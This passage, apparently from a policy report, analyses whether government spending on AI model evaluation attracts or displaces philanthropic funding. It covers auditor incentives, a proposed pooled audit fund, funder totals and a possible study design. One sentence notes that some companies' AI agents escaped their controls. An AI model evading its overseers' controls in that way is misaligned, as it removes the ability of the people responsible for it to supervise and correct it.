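Kalkar and colleagues compare developer-paid audits with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies therefore had a reason to rate securities generously, and investors trusted ratings that understated the risk.

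An AI auditor would face the same incentive. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $3 million a year and would probably keep it on for five years. A harsh first report could cost the auditor $12 million in later fees. Even an honest auditor could respond to this incentive by giving the developer the benefit of the doubt on a few close calls.

To remove that incentive, Kalkar and colleagues propose legally requiring developers to pay fees into a fund governed by a separate body. The fund's administrator would choose a qualified evaluator, assign it to a developer and pay it, so a developer that disliked a report could not give the next contract to someone else. Neither developers nor evaluators would help run the fund, and part of the money would go into a reserve for retesting disputed results.

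Compulsory funding has working models in other industries. American public companies fund the body that oversees their auditors through fees, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their clinical trials. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, with an initial $130 million over six years, to finance its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on its platforms. The board is legally separate from Meta but still relies on the company to top up the trust.

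Under a pooled fund, developers would still control the information an auditor needs, so Kalkar and colleagues also want an arbitrator with binding powers over access. The fund's administrator could come under political pressure or lack the expertise to choose good evaluators. Kalkar and some colleagues work at Humane Intelligence, which could benefit from a larger market for evaluations. Still, their proposal addresses the main weakness of the Illinois law, which is that it lets the developer pick its auditor.

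Either system could reduce donations. For example, donors might give an evaluator $10 million a year, $6 million for company audits and $4 million for developing new methods. If developers started paying for the audits, donors could withdraw $6 million without reducing the evaluator's work, or they could leave the money there to fund more research. A withdrawal would look like crowding out in the evaluator's accounts, but strictly it would not be, because regulation rather than government spending would have caused it.

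The fund would displace more philanthropy than the Illinois law would. Kalkar and colleagues want the fund to give grants for reusable methods, training and new evaluators, which donors now support through groups such as AVERI. Under the Illinois law, donors would probably keep paying for most of this work. METR, which refuses fees from the companies it assesses, might accept money from a fund those companies did not control.

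### Reallocation or growth?

Both kinds of work grew. Coefficient Giving funded AVERI while increasing its support for benchmarks, and METR raised far more than before while continuing to test capabilities. This is inconsistent with donors abandoning evaluation once the state began paying for it.

Audits may nevertheless have taken a larger share of the total. METR has published at least six reviews or investigations of companies since October 2025, so a general donation to METR probably pays for more company assessment than it did in 2023. METR says donations made possible both its measurements of AI capabilities and the *Frontier Risk Report*, but it doesn't show how much it spent on each. Its managers could have moved money from one to the other without any donor deciding to.

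Even a clear shift of philanthropic money toward audits would not show that governments caused it. Companies began using AI agents for much more of their own work, and some of those agents escaped the companies' controls. That would have made internal safeguards more urgent even without UK AISI.

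## Funding totals across the field and rival explanations

Donations to AI safety appear to have roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and most of the money was for work other than evaluation. The fullest list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a grantmaking platform which is itself on the list, last updated it on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
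|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | The funder's own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The funder's stated maximum, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
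| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost none | $11m | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | $10m | One year's share of a longer pledge |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donations so far, extended to a full year |
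| Transformative AI Fund | $1m | $4m | Manifund's estimate |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but both sums are rough, and some of the money appears twice. For example, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants itself. Manifund thinks these overlaps don't change the overall picture, which is probably right because Coefficient Giving alone makes up more than half of the 2026 sum.

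Other problems exaggerate the growth. Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Macroscopic also supports animal welfare, so not all of its $100 million will go to AI. Estimates can also change quickly. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected that Longview would give about $350 million in 2026, based on doubling the rise in its published total over the first half of the year. By November, Manifund had cut the estimate to $200 million.

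Coefficient Giving's row matters most, and the funder's own figures broadly support it. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for 2025, which is $58 million less than the total Manifund got by adding up the public grants lists of two of Coefficient Giving's funds. The two totals cover different sets of grants, but the gap for this one funder is still about two-thirds of UK AISI's annual budget.

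Much of the money supports work that has little to do with testing models. BlueDot pays people to change careers, Astralis promotes international cooperation, and Macroscopic funds research on the welfare of AI systems. Some of the money isn't for AI. In *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a reader who sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants by hand found that 86% of about $34 million, or roughly $29 million, went to AI.

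### The British budget beside the total

DSIT budgeted £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26, or about $88 million at recent exchange rates. The listed funders gave more than six times as much in 2025, so they would have matched the institute's whole budget if 16% of their money had gone to evaluation. In 2026 they expect to give about 23 times the institute's planned 2026/27 budget, so a little over 4% would be enough. This comparison overstates the donors' annual funding, because many of their 2026 grants cover two or three years of work.

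The institute's planned budget fell by £6 million in the year donations tripled, so growth in British spending can't have attracted the extra money. The Treasury's extra £120 million came too late in the year to explain most of the increase in donations. Donors could still have been responding late to the institute's creation in 2023, or to new laws that made evaluations more useful.

The flat budget did not reflect a general squeeze on research funding. In *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, ministers promised that DSIT's research budget would grow faster than inflation and total £58.5 billion over four years. UK AISI's £240 million is about 0.4% of that total.

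### Who funds the tests in system cards

Data from system cards separate evaluation from the other work that inflates the funding totals. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, matched every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to test.

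A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the outside evaluators. The study found that evaluators clustered around the same funders significantly more than they would by chance. The loss of one large funder could therefore affect several evaluators at once.

The mapping can't show whether government money attracted or displaced donations, because it doesn't track how funding changed over time. An evaluator with one government funder and three foundations looks the same on the map whether the foundations started giving after the government did, as crowding in predicts, or years earlier. It would also look the same if two other foundations had stopped giving when the government started. An evaluator that lost its donors and closed would not be on the map.

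The cards are also incomplete, since developers choose what to report and government testers may ask them to keep sensitive results private. A count of evaluations doesn't measure money, because a two-day test counts as much as a six-month one. The exercise would be much more useful if it were repeated for each year's system cards and included the date of every grant. It would also need to separate gifts from fees because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, frontier companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations.

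### Faster progress in AI

The most obvious rival explanation is that AI improved quickly and donors became worried. In that case, giving should rise for all kinds of AI safety work, including work that no government supports, and it should rise after new models and security incidents. If government spending attracted donations (crowding in), giving should rise most for the evaluators that governments chose or the tests that governments planned to use, and it should rise after budgets, contracts and laws.

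Coefficient Giving attributes its growth mainly to AI progress. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking cites the rise of AI agents that write code, AI companies' rapid revenue growth, and personal daily use of AI. Its biosecurity grants, which offer a rough comparison, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, then passed $150 million by September 2026. That is at least a fivefold increase, compared with a sixfold increase for its AI grants. If government spending on AI evaluation had been driving the growth, the AI grants should have outgrown the biosecurity grants by more.

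Biosecurity is an imperfect comparison because better AI makes biological threats more urgent, and UK AISI tests models for them. But Coefficient Giving is also giving a lot more to global health and farm animal welfare, and neither AI progress nor government testing is an obvious reason for those increases. Some of the growth in its AI grants may therefore come from something that affects all its causes, such as the new donors it expects.

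The grants Founders Pledge made for manipulation tests before the EU AI Office's August 2026 deadline are harder to explain by progress alone, because they were made to fit one regulator's timetable. But they were tiny compared with the growth in funding shown in the table.

### New money and new funders

AI has made many people rich, and some of them want to spend the money on making AI safer. If their wealth explains the rise in donations, giving should jump when employees and investors can sell shares, regardless of what governments do. Evaluators that refuse money connected with AI companies should also gain less than others. METR raised $71 million in six months while refusing donations from employees of frontier developers, so the wealth of current employees can't be the main reason for its growth. Former employees and outside investors could still have contributed.

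Most of this money had not arrived by the middle of 2026. The July *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* concluded that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly converted donors, and that the OpenAI Foundation was the exception among large funders. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects, predicts that billions of dollars will reach AI safety, some of it from employees of AI companies.

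Coefficient Giving is already preparing organisations for later donors, so expected wealth can raise donations before that wealth is given away. An evaluator might receive a large grant in 2026 because of a share sale expected in 2028, and that connection would be very difficult to detect in data on past grants.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for about a fifth of the increase between the two years ($250 million). In June it was finalising at least $130 million in grants under its AI resilience programme, which covers biological and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November it still had not published a list of the grants. An evaluator that needs to be independent of OpenAI might also turn the money down.

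Funders that already gave substantial sums in 2025 account for about two-thirds of the increase, and Coefficient Giving alone accounts for 46%, so new funders do not explain most of the rise. Some new funders also distribute money from established donors. The first donors to one of them, Lightcone Commons, included Jaan Tallinn, the long-standing donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money.

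Manifund lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's annual totals as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, so the fund's giving did not grow during the UK institute's first two years. The 2026 jump to $64 million came almost entirely from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder and provided $29 million of the main round. Tallinn provided $34 million, about as much as the fund had given in total the year before. A table that listed only the fund's name would make it look as if existing supporters had given more.

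Government spending may itself attract new funders, so their arrival doesn't rule out crowding in. On 13 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, the same month that the Treasury announced more money for UK AISI. Britain's public investment may have influenced Nvidia's choice of where to give support. But Nvidia sells the chips that AI research needs, so it also had a commercial reason to support British researchers, and a company's gift of computing power is different from a foundation's grant to an evaluator.

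### The hole that FTX left

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so did a philanthropic fund tied to it that had supported AI safety. If donors merely replaced that money over the following years, giving would have fallen and then recovered just as the British government entered the field. If this explanation is right, donations should return to roughly their earlier level and then stop rising, and organisations that lost FTX grants should benefit first.

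Readers disagree about whether funding fell in the years just after the collapse. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) covers funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation. One reader calculated from it that grants for long-term risks were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Another thought giving outside global health had been stable or growing. The data omit some important funders, so neither conclusion is secure.

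Even on the first reading, recovery can explain little of the increase. After a 13% fall, donations need to rise by only 15% to return to where they started, and Coefficient Giving's AI grants more than doubled in 2025 alone. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts FTX's lost AI safety grants at about $32 million a year. This unconfirmed figure is less than 3% of the increase in the table between 2025 and 2026.

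FTX still affects the choice of starting year. Some evaluators had just lost it as a donor in 2023, so in a study that starts then, gifts that only filled the gap could look as if the UK government had attracted them. If a study starts in 2022 and treats FTX's unusually generous last year as normal, the drop that followed could be mistaken for displacement.

### More expensive staff and computers

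Higher costs can increase donations without producing any more evaluation. Suppose an evaluator employs 20 people at $300,000 each, including overheads, for $6 million a year. If it then has to spend $450,000 each to keep them, its donors have to give $9 million a year for the same work. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger budgets, partly for computing power and partly for salaries high enough to attract the best staff.

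If higher costs explain the rise in funding, funding should grow faster than the number of staff or tests, including at evaluators with no connection to any government. If government spending attracts donors by making testing more useful, donors should fund more tests.

Government hiring could have helped raise evaluation nonprofits' costs, because UK AISI recruits from the same small group of researchers. If its hiring pushed up pay and donors covered the difference, government spending would have increased donations. That would count as crowding in, even though the extra money bought no additional testing. AI companies are a more likely cause of higher pay, because they pay much more than the British state can.

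### When the share falls and the sum rises

The answer can depend on how a researcher measures giving. In an invented example, a foundation gives $50 million to AI safety before a government enters the field, including $20 million to evaluators. A few years later, the foundation gives $200 million, including $40 million to evaluators. By then, the government gives the same evaluators $20 million, and their staff and computing costs have risen by half.

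| Measure | Before | After | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's gifts to evaluators | $20m | $40m | Crowding in |
| The same gifts at the earlier prices | $20m | $27m | A smaller amount of crowding in |
| Evaluation's share of the foundation's grants | 40% | 20% | Reallocation to other work |
| Foundation's share of the evaluators' income | 100% | 67% | Displacement |

Every row in the table is accurate, but the table can't show whether government spending displaced or attracted philanthropic funding, because that depends on how much the foundation would have given evaluators without the government spending. If the foundation would have kept evaluation at 40% of its grants, evaluators would have received $80 million from it, and each government dollar displaced two philanthropic dollars. If it would have given them $30 million, each government dollar attracted 50 cents of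 philanthropic funding.

A falling share is especially weak evidence when one large grant can change it. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, about 16% of the funder's expected AI total for 2026, which lowers the share of everything else it funds. The funder's 2025 figures are ambiguous in the same way.

### A study that could come close to an answer

A researcher would need to know the purpose and date of each grant, and much of the underlying data is public. Manifund's *Trace* is an open database of AI safety grants. Its sources include UK AISI, Coefficient Giving, FTX's archived website and American tax filings. By November 2026 it covered more than 4,900 grants, worth $3.5 billion in total, from over 800 funders.

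The researcher would have to clean these records first, because AI assigned most of the database's subject labels and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Two people who don't know which recipients had government money could instead read each grant description and sort the grants into capability evaluation, alignment audits, company audits or other work. For general grants, they would need the recipient's own accounts of how it spent the money. Labelling whole organisations would be quicker but would miss a shift like METR's from testing models to examining companies.

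Funders also publish grants late and revise them. By mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed about $287 million for 2026, less than a third of what it expected to commit, and they left out the grants to Resolution and Redwood Research. *Trace* has itemised only 9% of the estimated total for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. A study that stopped at the latest published grants would therefore show a fall in giving that never happened. The researcher should also trace money back to the original donor, spread multi-year grants over the years they cover, and exclude fees and investment gains. Investment gains can matter because Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares (*Support us*).

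With clean data, a researcher could compare evaluation subjects that governments began funding at different times. Suppose donors cut their grants for cyber tests soon after a government bought such tests, while grants for manipulation tests kept growing. That would suggest crowding out, provided the two kinds of grant had followed similar trends beforehand. Even then, an advance in AI hacking could have both prompted the government contract and changed donors' priorities.

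Researchers could deal with that problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off in public grant competitions, as in the British lottery study, because both groups face the same advances in AI. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, covered in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and the Alignment Project, which turned down 41 shortlisted applicants, would both suit this comparison. UK AISI would have to share its scores, and the researchers would need to follow applicants for several years.

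The study's main weakness would be its small number of applicants. Suppose each winner receives the Challenge Fund's maximum of £200,000, about $270,000, and the donations that applicants later attract vary with a standard deviation of $500,000. With 20 applicants on each side of the cut-off, the estimated difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about $310,000, so the study might fail to detect displacement even if donors withdrew a dollar for every dollar of the grant. An 80% chance of detecting complete displacement would require about 55 applicants on each side, and the same chance of detecting displacement of half the grant would require about 220. Combining several competitions would help, but many of the applicants would be universities. Brundage and colleagues describe the specialised private evaluators as a small group, with examples including METR, Apollo Research,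 SecureBio and Irregular.

The comparison would also miss donors who hold back because UK AISI tests models itself, since that effect applies to both winners and losers and cancels out. To detect it, a researcher could ask funders for their records of rejected applications and check whether grantmakers gave government testing as a reason. The researcher could also have grantmakers judge realistic proposals, telling a randomly chosen group that UK AISI already did similar work and telling the rest nothing about it. Smaller recommended grants from the first group would be direct evidence of crowding out, although people may judge a hypothetical proposal differently from one that spends real money.
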